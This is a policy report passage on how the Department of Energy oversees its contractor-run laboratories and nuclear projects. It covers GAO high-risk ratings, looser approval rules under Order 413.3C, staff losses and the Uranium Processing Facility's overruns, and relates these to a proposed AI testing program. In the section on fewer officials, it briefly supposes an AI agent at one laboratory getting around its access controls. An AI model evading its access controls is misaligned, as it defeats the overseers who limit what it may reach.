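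The commissioners blamed many of the problems on "broken trust" between DOE and its laboratories. They thought DOE was too averse to risk, that its headquarters and field offices had different attitudes to risk, and that DOE therefore controlled individual transactions too closely. Reviewers had made similar criticisms for 40 years, mostly without effect, and DOE had no standing body to push recommendations through and track whether they worked. The commissioners recommended that other program offices copy the way the Office of Science reviews its laboratories, with regular assessments by experts from universities, industry and other laboratories. They also said these problems did not detract from the laboratories' "remarkable contributions."

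Interviews are good at revealing distrust, but they are a poor way to measure how much a review costs or how many failures it prevents. Laboratory staff also have an interest in less supervision. Still, the three groups included experienced managers from outside DOE, and none of them thought that more checks alone would solve the problem.

### A reform that nobody measured

NNSA tried to reform itself in 2022 with the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative. The initiative's six-member team criticized annual award fees and made 18 recommendations on contracting, hiring, project management and relations with the laboratories. NNSA turned the recommendations into 15 reforms, each with its own implementation team, and considered 11 complete when GAO reviewed the effort in February 2025.

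By September 2024, NNSA had disbanded the structure through which the teams reported and had not decided who would oversee later improvements or check on their progress. GAO examined the plans for six reforms in areas prone to waste or mismanagement. The plans were strongest on leadership attention, but most fell short on setting goals, collecting data and monitoring results, so the agency had no good way to tell whether the reforms had worked. NNSA agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

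### Too much control or too little?

GAO has reported for more than 30 years that DOE oversees its operators inadequately, while the 2015 commission found that DOE controlled them excessively. Both can be true of the same office, because officials who spend time approving small items have less left for large ones.

Laboratories may spend part of their budgets on exploratory research that their directors choose, but the law required DOE to review each of these projects individually, and there were 1,662 in fiscal 2014. The commission suspected that periodic audits or reviews of a sample might be enough.

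Meanwhile, officials missed trouble on projects that cost far more. NNSA found in its own analysis of the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee that poor contractor oversight and unreliable performance data had contributed to its late discovery of serious cost and schedule growth. The project was large enough to get the fullest set of reviews under DOE's rules, and more paperwork would not have helped much if the data were wrong.

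Contractor assurance systems were supposed to direct attention to the most serious risks, but the department has struggled to judge whether they do. GAO's *DOE Contracting*, published in August 2026, looked at three cleanup field offices. Those at Hanford and Idaho had rated their contractors' systems effective, although neither had defined "effective" or set criteria for it. The Los Alamos office had not determined whether its contractor's system was effective. At Hanford, the contractor reviewed a sample of its own most serious issues from January 2022 to October 2023 and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented nearly 40 percent of the sample.

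In the system's defense, the contractor found this problem itself. But a rating of effective seems hard to justify for a system that wrongly closed so many serious issues. These were also cleanup contractors, and a research laboratory's system might be better or worse.

The Office of Science is the best evidence that the type of oversight matters more than the amount. In 2008, GAO credited the office's success with construction partly to frequent peer reviews, in which experts from outside a project examine its design, cost and schedule. The reviews exposed problems before they did much damage. But the office mostly builds research facilities, and its methods may not work as well at a plutonium plant.

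The two complaints do conflict over some requirements. Standard injury reports, for instance, take up every laboratory's time, but they are worth the time if headquarters staff read them, because they let headquarters compare sites and notice trends.

### The March 2025 memorandum

Since 2025, the department has been testing what happens when it loosens control over construction. Its rules for capital projects, Order 413.3B, applied to buildings and major equipment costing more than $50 million. They set five points, called critical decisions, at which someone had to approve a project before it could continue:

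1. DOE needs the project.
2. One option is the best, at a preliminary range of costs.
3. The project has a performance baseline, meaning a fixed cost, completion date and scope.
4. Construction can start.
5. The project is finished or ready to operate.

The person who gives these approvals is the project management executive. For costlier projects, it was a more senior federal official.

On March 21, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a memorandum that raised the limit for delegating approvals from $50 million to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, it limited independent reviews to specific critical decisions, provided the project was going well. Reviews of projects above $1 billion did not change. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Wright argued that some weapons sites still relied on buildings from the Manhattan Project and that reform would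 speed up replacing them.

Within weeks, lawmakers raised concerns in a letter to GAO that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) posted. They called efficiency a laudable aim but warned that curtailing oversight carried significant risks. GAO began an audit that June and published *DOE Project Streamlining* on July 16, 2026.

In January 2026, DOE and NNSA had 80 active construction projects at contractor-run laboratories and weapons sites, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion. The memorandum's changes could affect the 66 projects expected to cost $1 billion or less, as well as future ones. Of these 66 projects, 41 were expected to cost $300 million or less and 25 between $300 million and $1 billion.

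The Office of Science acted first, in April 2025, when it gave the directors of nine laboratories the power to approve critical decisions for 20 projects. Laboratory directors work for the contractor, so the organization carrying out a project now also decides whether it may proceed. Fifteen of the projects were already under construction, and one was finished by September. The 20 projects included a $150 million supercomputer project at Lawrence Berkeley and a utilities project there that could cost as much as $386 million, well over the limit.

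As conditions of the delegation, each director had to accept the responsibility in writing, set milestones and keep reporting performance data to DOE, which could revoke the authority if a project had persistent problems. The Office of Science kept control of eight smaller projects for reasons that included laboratory staff shortages, poor performance, unsettled plans and nuclear hazards. The Office of Nuclear Energy delegated two more projects to the director of Idaho National Laboratory.

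NNSA refused to delegate any of its 13 projects in this range after its lawyers advised that a project management executive performs inherently governmental functions. Another part of DOE gave contractors the executive's authority, which NNSA considered illegal for them to hold.

This disagreement also matters for AI because, if approving a $100 million building is not an inherently governmental function, a future Secretary might argue that a laboratory director could approve some AI security plans or test results on the government's behalf.

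### The case for speed and the case for caution

Office of Science officials told GAO that laboratory directors were already reviewing the documents later sent to Washington for approval. They considered the federal step duplicative and expected that removing it would save time and money. With fewer reviews of projects that were going well, experts could spend more time on risky ones. NNSA officials said that reviews can cause delays when they are badly coordinated or produce unclear recommendations, but that well-run reviews help managers allocate resources.

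This argument is reasonable for a $90 million office building of a kind the laboratory has built many times. But a duplicate check has some value when the first checker works for the organization that wants the project. A laboratory director has good reasons to want a new building and, because DOE reimburses the costs, less reason than taxpayers to worry about the price.

GAO's main concern was the loss of peer reviews. Officials had interpreted the memorandum as ending the requirement for these reviews because they take place between critical decisions, not when the decisions are made. Eight laboratory projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion were already approved for construction, with schedules of about five to almost 12 years. Under the old rules, each would have had a peer review at least once a year. GAO warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and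 delay the discovery of problems. Staff would also have fewer chances to learn from other projects.

GAO found that too little time had passed to tell whether the changes had had any effect, good or bad. DOE had not set specific goals or measures for assessing them. The Office of Science had not estimated how much time or money it would save and had no plan to do so. Officials intended to rely on the annual evaluations that determine contractors' fees, each of which covers a single site.

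DOE agreed to improve and plans to compare streamlined projects with similar ones that follow the traditional process by September 30, 2027, using data it already collects. The comparison could easily make the reform look more effective than it is. The Office of Science chose which projects to delegate and did not delegate some that were performing poorly, so the delegated group should do better even if delegation has no effect. Most of the delegated projects had also passed the main planning decisions under federal control. A fairer test would follow new projects from the start, but that would take years.

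### The new order

When GAO spoke to DOE in March 2026, the formal revision of Order 413.3B was on hold and had no completion date. On August 5, less than three weeks after GAO published its findings, Deputy Secretary James Danly approved a replacement, Order 413.3C. The table compares the cost thresholds in the two orders, using GAO as the source for the old order and DOE for the new one.

| Requirement | Order 413.3B | Order 413.3C |
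|---|---|---|
| Deputy Secretary approves critical decisions | $750 million and up | $1 billion and up |
| Under secretary approves | $100 million to $750 million | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Head of program office approves | $50 million to $100 million | $50 million to $300 million |
| Regular peer reviews | $100 million and up | $300 million and up |
| Review of the baseline by experts outside the program office | $100 million and up | $300 million and up |
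| Independent cost estimate before the baseline and before construction | $100 million and up | $100 million and up |

Officials at each level may delegate further. The new order lets them hand authority to a contractor for projects under $300 million, and for larger ones if the contractor has a sustained record of success and the risk is relatively low (the order's example is standard commercial construction). A hall for AI computers might qualify, and a laboratory could then approve most stages of its own data center. The head of the program office or someone more senior would still make the first decision, which is whether DOE needs the project.

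Peer reviews were cut less than GAO had feared. Projects above $300 million still need one every year, so the cut affects those between $100 million and $300 million. Congress protects the independent cost estimates through its annual spending laws.

The order applies to NNSA and covers its plants as well as its laboratories. But an internal order can't override federal limits on what contractors may decide, so NNSA's lawyers could still object to delegation.

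One provision lets a program office gain an exemption from some requirements if, over three years, it finishes 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of their original cost and schedule. The office must also have more than five projects under way and a competent project management staff. The Deputy Secretary must withdraw the exemption if the office falls below the standard. Defense nuclear facilities are not eligible. The provision ties an office's freedom to measured results, which the March 2025 memorandum did only vaguely.

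### A wider rewrite of the rules

Order 413.3C was part of a larger overhaul, first known as Project Velocity. On August 13, 2026, DOE announced new directives for its laboratories, plants and sites. DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presented the changes as a response to three decades of advice from Congress, GAO and others about needless complexity. DOE said it had consulted laboratory leaders and would maintain rigorous safety and security standards.

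Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports about 58 revised or canceled directives, 34 of them in the laboratory's contract. The changes reached some contracts quickly. At Fermilab, a single contract modification on August 18 added 26 new or revised orders and removed eight old ones.

Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that write DOE's budget, asked the inspector general to investigate changes to the department's directives. They counted 46 revised directives and four canceled ones in their November 20 letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted. They wrote that the changes weakened safety protections, ended standardized reporting of injuries and other incidents, and removed formal ways to resolve disputes. They also asked whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of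 the new language.

Fermilab's list supports part of their complaint. The lab dropped orders on safety reporting, reporting unusual events, and handling staff members' technical disagreements about safety, though other orders may now cover some of these requirements. The inspector general can find out, but the review would probably take many months. Once Democrats take over Congress in January, Kaptur and Murray may be able to hold their own hearings.

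A standard way to report incidents would be especially useful for AI work. If an AI agent at one laboratory got around its access controls, other laboratories running similar agents would need to know quickly. If the department let each operator decide what to report, it might learn of the incident late or not at all.

### Fewer officials

DOE loosened these controls while it was losing staff. In 2025, more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees left, a drop of over 20 percent, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). Some took the Trump administration's offer to resign in return for a period of continued pay, while others retired or left through other personnel actions. A government-wide hiring freeze from January to October made them hard to replace.

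The total does not show how many of the departed employees oversaw laboratories. A cut in one office could greatly affect one program without affecting another.

The clearest loss of capacity was at the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which oversees energy projects rather than laboratories. GAO found that its staff fell from 285 in January 2025 to 42 in June. That November, the office was still responsible for 104 projects and $18.4 billion in committed funds. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) warned that DOE might be unable to oversee the money robustly.

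A smaller federal staff makes delegation more attractive but riskier. DOE can take back approval authority from a laboratory director when a project goes wrong, but only if an official reads the monthly data and knows enough to question it.

DOE told the inspector general that it was prioritizing hiring for critical positions and offering recruitment incentives. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* found that the department's activity had begun to recover, but warned that it risked falling short without more hiring for the right jobs.

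## What the GAO high-risk listing measures

GAO's High-Risk List covers federal activities that are vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. GAO started it in 1990 with 14 areas, including DOE's contract management. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), the latest edition, lists 38 areas and still includes DOE.

In 2009, GAO narrowed the high-risk listing to two of DOE's offices, which oversee only four of the 17 laboratories, so it doesn't cover the whole department. The ratings concern management reform, not the quality of the laboratories' science.

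### Getting on the list and getting off it

When deciding whether to list an activity, GAO considers how the activity's failure could affect national security, public safety, the economy and other interests, and whether the responsible agency is already fixing the problem. At least $1 billion must be at risk.

An agency has to meet five criteria to get off the list:

1. **Leadership commitment:** top officials strongly support the reforms.
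2. **Capacity:** the agency has the people and resources to fix the problems.
3. **Action plan:** the agency has found the root causes and has a plan to deal with them.
4. **Monitoring:** the agency tracks whether its fixes work and last, and has someone independent confirm it.
5. **Demonstrated progress:** the agency can show that its fixes are taking effect.

GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. "Met" means no significant work remains. "Partially met" means the agency has taken some but not all of the necessary steps, so it can describe an agency that has barely started or one that has nearly finished. When an area has distinct parts, GAO rates each part and then combines the ratings.

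A listing carries no penalty and has its effect by attracting attention. The law requires the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to review the programs on the list. Since 2021, OMB has met with GAO and agency leaders to discuss 23 of the areas. In February 2025, GAO told Congress that progress has typically needed OMB's active involvement, commitment from agency leaders, and action or oversight by Congress.

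GAO attributes about $36 billion in financial benefits since 1990 to progress in the DOE area. The total appears to include savings that DOE has not yet made. For example, GAO expects the department to save about $7.5 billion by setting some of Hanford's radioactive waste in grout, a cement-like material, instead of glass. Those savings depend on DOE and its regulators carrying out an agreement they proposed in 2024.

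### How DOE's entry shrank

The 1990 listing covered contract management across the department. In January 2009, GAO narrowed it to NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management to recognize progress at the Office of Science.

GAO narrowed the entry again to focus on work costing $750 million or more, because DOE had become better at managing smaller projects. GAO's 2015 update and its 2019 account, *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, both date this change to February 2013. Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements* instead gives the year as 2019, citing a GAO footnote.

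In 2015, GAO applied the limit to both contracts and projects, while its 2019 wording seems to apply it only to projects. The 2025 entry doesn't mention the limit, and it counts NNSA's cost overruns on projects of $100 million or more.

These changes matter for AI because the high-risk listing covers only some of the laboratories proposed for AI work. It includes NNSA's three weapons laboratories but not Oak Ridge or Argonne, which have supercomputers. Savannah River, the fourth laboratory under a listed office, has had little part in the AI proposals.

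### What the Office of Science did

GAO reviewed 42 Office of Science projects in May 2008, less than a year before taking the office off the high-risk list. The projects were under way or finished between fiscal 2003 and 2007. GAO didn't fully trust DOE's project database, so it collected the figures from the laboratories.

The Office of Science had completed 27 of its 42 projects, 24 of them within their original cost and 21 on time. GAO counted a project as meeting a target if any overrun was less than 10 percent. Nine of the 15 unfinished projects seemed likely to meet both targets. A year earlier, GAO had found that eight of ten major construction projects at the other two offices had exceeded their first cost estimates. This comparison is too favorable to the Office of Science, because its projects included routine jobs such as heating and air-conditioning upgrades.

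GAO thought good management explained much of the office's success. The office's leaders made clear that budgets were firm, and officials told GAO that asking for more money was normally not an option. The laboratories also worked hard to find experienced people. Oak Ridge struggled at first to staff the Spallation Neutron Source, a large facility that uses neutron beams to study materials, so it offered incentives to recruit and keep staff and borrowed experts from other laboratories.

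Outside reviews also made a big difference. DOE's rules required one or two independent reviews over the life of a project, but some Office of Science projects had as many as 17. Panels of up to 30 experts from other sites checked the design, cost, schedule, management and safety. These experts had often seen the same problems on their own projects and could warn when an estimate was too optimistic.

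The Office of Science sometimes met its targets by building less. To stay within budget, the Spallation Neutron Source's project team cut five of the ten scientific instruments in the project's baseline. DOE's inspector general and the office disagreed about whether the cuts hurt the facility, partly because the office had defined the project's technical goals so broadly that it was hard to tell. GAO found no other project with the same problem but recommended that DOE define technical goals more clearly.

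The office's removal from the list in 2009 doesn't show that the office is well run now. It has since let laboratory directors approve some of their own projects, and DOE now requires fewer peer reviews. If the reviews were as useful as GAO thought, the office may find it harder to repeat its earlier results.

### The ratings since 2015

The table gives GAO's ratings from 2015, 2019 and 2025. The 2015 and 2019 ratings cover NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management together.

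| Criterion | Both offices, 2015 | Both offices, 2019 | NNSA, 2025 | Environmental Management, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Capacity | Not met | Not met | Partially met | Partially met |
| Action plan | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Monitoring | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Met |
| Demonstrated progress | Not met | Partially met | Partially met | Partially met |

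The combined rating for 2025 was the same as NNSA's, with one criterion met and four partially met. It had not changed since 2023, even though the cleanup office had improved on two criteria.

NNSA had several plans for improving its management, but GAO wanted a single plan that connected them. The agency was short of federal staff and still lacked good measures of its 2022 reforms. Most of its small construction projects had met their cost targets or were likely to, but its large ones had done less well.

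The Office of Environmental Management is closer to getting off the list. In 2020 it began requiring its sites to find the root causes of serious overruns and delays, which helped it meet the criterion for an action plan. But it was short of nuclear safety specialists and electrical engineers, and 44 percent of its staff will be eligible to retire by 2030. GAO wrote that it might be able to remove the office from the list once the office finished its reforms, which would take several years.

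GAO was somewhat generous in raising its rating of the office's monitoring to "met", partly because of procedural revisions that the office had not yet finished. The revisions were meant to stop the office from leaving its own mistakes out of its analyses, which GAO had previously found it sometimes did. For example, the office hired an inexperienced contractor for work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. The work ran late and over budget, but the office's analysis of the causes didn't mention its choice of contractor.

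GAO last updated the ratings in February 2025, considering only what agencies had done by the beginning of January, and the next update is due in 2027. The ratings predate DOE's recent staff losses and its looser rules on construction. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that NNSA's overruns on major projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since GAO's 2023 assessment. NNSA's ratings for capacity or progress could fall in the next update, but GAO has not said so.

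### Canceled contracts and missing records

In November 2024, GAO published an audit of how DOE plans its purchases, after congressional committees and companies complained about slow competitions and canceled awards. The audit covered 20 contracts from fiscal 2017 to 2022. DOE's offices followed eight of the ten planning practices GAO checked, including market research and written plans. But they didn't always prepare an independent estimate of what the contract should cost, or show that they had considered lessons from earlier purchases.

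DOE also couldn't readily say how many competitions and awards it had canceled. Its contract database omitted some cancellations that GAO found in other records. According to Exchange Monitor, the missing cancellations included contracts for liquid waste at Savannah River and for closing waste tanks at Hanford. In both cases, DOE made an award, faced a protest from a losing bidder and then dropped the award. NNSA's canceled award for Pantex and Y-12 followed a similar course.

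DOE officials told GAO that cancellations were rare, but even a few can do a lot of damage when the contracts are so large. Changes to what DOE wanted contributed to most of the cancellations and terminations, and the department had not looked into why. A contract for AI work would be especially exposed to this problem because the technology could change a great deal between the first draft and the award.

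GAO made 12 recommendations. By September 2026, DOE had carried out eight of them, including all three addressed to NNSA. DOE now tells officials in its purchasing guide to record lessons throughout a competition, even if they cancel it. The changes were fairly simple, yet the cleanup office, which had better ratings than NNSA, had completed neither of its two recommendations, which concerned keeping records of canceled competitions.

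### A contract meant to pay for results

The cleanup office has also tried a new kind of contract. Its older contracts generally set out all the work before the award, but since December 2019 it has chosen a contractor for up to 15 years of work and then negotiated the details in separate task orders. Each cleanup order is supposed to lead to an "end state," a defined result such as a working plant that removes mercury from water at Oak Ridge.

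The idea is sensible because nobody can predict ten years of nuclear cleanup in detail. But the office negotiates most of the price and scope after it has chosen a contractor, when no rival can offer a better deal. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that contractors considerably influenced how the office defined the end states.

By March 2025, the office had awarded 57 task orders worth nearly $20 billion, but only 29 had a defined end state. The others covered support work or cleanup whose end state the office had not yet settled. GAO examined nine completed orders. Three had no end state, and contractors did not consistently achieve the end states in the other six. In three of those six, the office cut or postponed some of the work after awarding the order.

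GAO also found that changes after the award had added more than $500 million to the cost of the 19 orders it examined. The value of one order in Nevada rose by 150 percent, or about $76 million. Orders that made the contractor bear more of the risk generally had the smallest increases, but the office more often used types that left the risk with the government. The type of contract may not have caused the difference, because contractors may refuse to take the risk on the least predictable jobs, which would probably have gone over budget anyway.

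GAO blamed the office's headquarters for not adequately overseeing whether orders reached their end states. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the "met" rating for monitoring that GAO had given the office 17 months earlier. DOE fully accepted five of GAO's six recommendations and partly accepted the other.

### What the ratings leave out

None of the criteria concerns the quality of an office's research, so an office could do excellent technical work and stay on the list for decades. GAO doesn't assess how well Livermore's physicists understand weapons or whether Los Alamos could design a good test for an AI model. The DOE entry does not cover AI work.

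Ratings from different years are also hard to compare. DOE met three of the five criteria in 2013 but only one in 2015. According to GAO, DOE had earned its 2013 rating for demonstrated progress largely through its smaller projects, which GAO then removed from the listed area because they had improved. DOE's rating fell partly because the 2015 assessment covered only the large projects, where the department still had serious trouble.

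The number of open recommendations is not a good measure either. It rose from 51 in December 2018 to 179 in January 2025, but GAO adds recommendations whenever it does more audits.

The capacity criterion, which covers whether DOE has enough capable federal staff to fix its contracting problems, is the most relevant to AI because a testing program would need such staff to supervise the laboratories. But GAO found shortages in specialties other than AI, so the rating can't show whether DOE could hire people who understand frontier models.

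### Thirty-six years on the list

DOE's 36 years on the high-risk list could be evidence that the department is bad at reforming itself, even if a listing can't show how well it does technical work. The Secretary of Energy set up a Contract Reform Team in 1993, and GAO's *High-Risk Series* reported in 1997 that the effort raised expectations of improvement. By January 2005, DOE had introduced more management tools, but GAO found that conditions "have not substantially changed," according to the summaries in *General Accounting Office (GAO) Reports*.

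DOE then tried a more systematic approach, drawing up a plan in 2008 to fix its ten most significant problems. In 2011 it announced that it had dealt with most of the root causes, but it had found six more barriers in 2010, and by December 2014 it had a draft report with 21 new recommendations. GAO described this as a cycle in which DOE announced fixes, declared them successful and then found more to fix. In 2018 the cleanup office began another study of root causes, DOE's fourth in ten years, and GAO found that this study didn't build on the earlier ones.

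Some of GAO's complaints have hardly changed. In 2006, GAO found that DOE was inconsistent in sharing lessons from past contract awards, and it found much the same in 2024. DOE has also been slow to act on the recommendations GAO considers most important. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), DOE had 27 priority recommendations in June 2024 and had carried out only three of them by April 2025.

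DOE has been on the high-risk list longer than any area that GAO has ever removed. GAO has removed 29 areas since 1990. More than half had been on the list for six years or less, and the longest stay was 29 years. Some of those areas were easier to close, such as the census or the Year 2000 computer problem, which had a natural end date.

DOE's entry on the GAO high-risk list covers much less in 2026 than it did in 1990. GAO dropped the Office of Science and then the smaller projects as they improved, leaving the nuclear construction and cleanup work that would be hard for anyone to manage. GAO's ratings for that work have also improved since 2015, when DOE failed three of the five criteria outright.

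On balance, the listing is good evidence that DOE reforms slowly, but weak evidence that it can't reform. GAO removed the Office of Science after 19 years, but it had originally listed the whole department, so the office may never have been among the worst offenders. The AI program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would last only seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the program began with poor contracts or too few qualified officials, it could expire before DOE fixed these problems.

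## Cost overruns and delays in large nuclear projects

Large nuclear construction and cleanup projects have kept DOE on the high-risk list, and the department's critics usually cite their costs. These projects have run over budget, but the size of the overruns depends on which baseline estimate is used and which projects are counted. Some of the causes are specific to nuclear buildings, while others could affect any work DOE contracts out.

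### Baselines and reserves

DOE's early estimate for a construction project is a range. After several years of design work, when the design is mostly complete, officials replace the range with a performance baseline. NNSA approves the baseline and the start of construction at the same time. GAO treats the baseline as the agency's commitment to Congress and measures overruns against it.

The baseline includes money for things that might go wrong. Management reserve covers risks the contractor is responsible for, such as accidents and errors. Contingency covers risks outside the contractor's control, such as new regulations or a smaller budget than expected. Suppose a contractor expects a building to cost $80 million, and the baseline adds $20 million for risks. If the building costs $95 million, it is officially under budget, even though it cost 19 percent more than the contractor expected.

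The amount set aside depends on the confidence level, which is the estimated chance that the project will stay within its baseline. A cautious official can ask for 90 percent confidence and get a larger baseline that the project is less likely to exceed.

During construction, DOE requires contractors to use earned value management, which compares the work done with the work planned and the money spent. Suppose a contractor planned to finish work budgeted at $10 million by June, but finished only $8 million of it and spent $12 million. The project is $2 million behind schedule and $4 million over cost. Managers who see those figures in June may have years to fix the problem.

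When a project can't meet its baseline, DOE must either end it or approve a new baseline, a step known as rebaselining. The program office must also find the root causes and write a plan to correct them. Rebaselining makes sense because managers can't control a project using a target it can no longer meet, but it can also make a bad record look good. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), 13 NNSA projects were meeting their current baselines in April 2025, but nine of them had exceeded their original baselines at least once.

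### How the starting estimate changes an overrun

NNSA is building the Uranium Processing Facility at its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to process enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and for the Navy's reactor fuel. The project's current cost baseline is $10.35 billion. The table shows how much the cost has grown from each estimate GAO reported.

| Starting estimate | Amount ($ billion) | Growth to $10.35 billion |
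|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 2004 | 1.1 | 841% |
| Top of the 2007 range | 3.5 | 196% |
| Top of the 2010 range | 6.5 | 59% |
| Original baseline, March 2018 | 6.5 | 59% |
| Revised baseline, December 2024 | 10.35 | 0% |

GAO measures from the 2018 baseline and finds a 59 percent overrun for the whole facility. Measured from the 2004 estimate, the cost has grown more than ninefold. The 2018 baseline is the better test of how well NNSA and its contractor managed construction, because nobody had designed the building in 2004. But the early estimate also matters because officials choose projects partly by their early estimates, and one that is far too low can lead them to start a project they would otherwise have rejected.

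These percentages are not adjusted for changes in what NNSA is buying. In 2004 it planned to replace four old buildings, but the new facility will now replace only one. The dollar figures also include inflation, which accounts for some of the cost growth over 20 years.

### NNSA's projects under construction

In February 2026, GAO assessed 28 major NNSA projects, each expected to cost at least $100 million and together more than $30 billion. Twelve were still in design, and the other 16 had cost and schedule baselines. Between GAO's 2023 assessment and June 2025, the combined overrun of those 16 grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delay grew from nine years to 30.

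| Project | Site | Original baseline ($ million) | Overrun ($ million) | Overrun | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Processing Facility, main building | Y-12 | 4,732 | 2,718 | 57% | 73 |
| Uranium Processing Facility, salvage building | Y-12 | 1,180 | 1,070 | 91% | 73 |
| X-ray machine for plutonium experiments | Nevada | 1,800 | 391 | 22% | 32 |
| Tunnels and utilities for the X-ray machine | Nevada | 560 | 270 | 48% | 35 |
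| Calciner, which dries uranium solutions | Y-12 | 108 | 105 | 97% | 51 |
| New security perimeter | Y-12 | 160 | 105 | 66% | 33 |
| High-explosives laboratory | Pantex | 228 | 72 | 32% | 12 |
| Uranium Processing Facility, support building | Y-12 | 140 | 42 | 30% | −2 |
| Uranium purification equipment | Y-12 | 101 | 38 | 38% | 35 |
| Fire alarms in plutonium buildings | Los Alamos | 236 | 12 | 5% | 17 |
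| Six projects with no reported overrun | Los Alamos, Savannah River | 5,002 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14,247** | **4,823** | **34%** | **359** |

The 16 projects overran their combined baselines of $14,247 million by $4,823 million, or 34 percent. Two Uranium Processing Facility buildings account for $3,788 million of the overrun. The other projects overran their combined baselines of $8,335 million by $1,035 million, or 12 percent.

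The 12 percent figure is probably too low, because it includes six projects that had reported no overrun. NNSA was reviewing or revising the baselines of three of them, and the other three had baselines too new to judge their performance against. The remaining eight projects were 31 percent over their baselines. In NNSA's defense, one bad project arguably dominates the total overrun.

The three newest projects had also become more expensive before they had baselines. The baseline for installing plutonium equipment at Los Alamos was about $500 million above the top of the project's preliminary range and almost ten years later. The baseline for diluting surplus plutonium at Savannah River was almost $400 million above the preliminary estimate, and the one for an entrance building at Los Alamos was $79 million above its range. The overrun total excludes this growth of nearly $1 billion.

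GAO also left out projects run by NNSA's Office of Naval Reactors, which follows its own, similar procedures. The office's plant for handling spent submarine and ship fuel had a baseline cost of $1,687 million but is now expected to cost $4,533 million. Including it would raise the overall overrun from 34 to 48 percent. GAO left out supercomputers as well, because DOE manages them under a different order.

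The 30-year delay is the sum of all the projects' delays, which average just under two years. The sum counts the Uranium Processing Facility's six-year delay twice, once for each of its two largest buildings. Counting that delay once gives about 24 years.

Some of the forecasts were too pessimistic. In June 2025, NNSA officials expected to finish the security perimeter at Y-12 in April 2028, 33 months late, but NNSA (2026) announced its completion in June 2026, 11 months late. In July, NNSA (2026) authorized the startup of the calciner, which had not been due for completion until December 2027.

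Still, NNSA aims to complete 90 percent of its projects within 10 percent of their cost baselines. In June 2025 only seven of these 16 were within that limit, and six of the seven were the projects whose baselines were new or under review.

### The Uranium Processing Facility

The new facility is mainly meant to replace Building 9212, which dates from 1945 and doesn't meet modern nuclear safety codes for earthquakes or high winds. NNSA originally wanted to move laboratory work, weapon assembly and metal machining into the new facility too. In 2012, after the Army Corps of Engineers challenged the project's cost estimate, NNSA dropped those functions from the project and decided to keep using the older buildings for at least 20 more years.

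Two months later, NNSA found that the planned equipment wouldn't fit inside the building. The contractor had mismanaged its subcontractors' design work. NNSA expected raising the roof to cost another $540 million. Consolidated Nuclear Security, a company led by the engineering firm Bechtel, took over the site in 2014.

The project then went better for a few years. The new contractor prepared the site and built an electrical substation for less than estimated. In March 2018 the Deputy Secretary of Energy approved the $6.5 billion baseline, with completion due in December 2025. DOE estimated an 85 percent chance of meeting that baseline.

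GAO reports four root causes for the $3.85 billion increase that followed, based on reviews by NNSA and DOE's Office of Project Management:

1. **Poor contractor performance.** Missed deliveries of equipment forced the contractor to keep changing its plans, and the resulting inefficiency helped to raise subcontractors' costs by about $770 million.
2. **The COVID-19 pandemic.** Direct costs, such as extra buses and cleaning, came to $34.1 million.
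3. **Scarce workers and higher prices.** These had added more than $330 million by July 2022.
4. **Budget shortfalls.** The contractor reported rising costs too late for DOE to include them in its annual budget request.

The amounts in the list add up to about $1.1 billion, less than a third of the increase. NNSA did not estimate how much of the rest came from each cause. The pandemic directly accounted for less than 1 percent of the increase, but it also disrupted suppliers.

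Published figures for the delay differ because some measure to project completion and others to full operations. DOE moved completion from December 2025 to January 2032, a delay of six years, and full operations from 2026 to 2034, a delay of eight years. The eight-year figure matters more for the weapons program and the Navy because they need a working plant.

The delay also has costs beyond the overrun. The contractor estimated that NNSA would need about $463 million to keep Building 9212 running safely from 2026 to 2035. NNSA has also put another uranium project at Y-12 on hold because overruns elsewhere on the site left it short of money.

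### Why the warnings came late

NNSA told GAO that the Uranium Processing Facility was on schedule and within budget, and GAO reported this in March 2020. By July, officials could see that the project was falling behind. They moved unfinished tasks to later dates, so the project appeared on schedule in reports until May 2021.

By April 2021 the contractor had also spent $367 million of its $412 million management reserve, with more than four years of work left. Each withdrawal reduced the gap between planned and actual costs, so the reports understated the project's cost problems.

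DOE's Office of Project Management also found, in a 2023 review of the earned value system, that the contractor had put work such as testing into tasks with no budget of their own and paid for it from two shared accounts. Earned value management can't detect delays in such tasks because their budgeted value is zero. The shared accounts nearly doubled, growing by $948 million, which was about a quarter of the project's total increase.

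The contractor formally warned NNSA of the higher costs in July 2022, three months after DOE had sent its annual budget request to Congress. DOE then had to ask Congress to move about $200 million from other programs.

Federal officials share the blame. The Office of Project Management found that neither the contractor nor NNSA's project office at Y-12 was committed to using the earned value system properly. The project office disagreed and cited other assessments. But its own 2024 review of lessons learned found that its leaders had tended to trust their personal observations and their relationship with the contractor over the data.

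Because this failure had little to do with uranium, an office supervising AI tests could repeat it. The office would also depend on a contractor's progress reports, and it could trust the contractor's managers more than the evidence.

### Fixing the project

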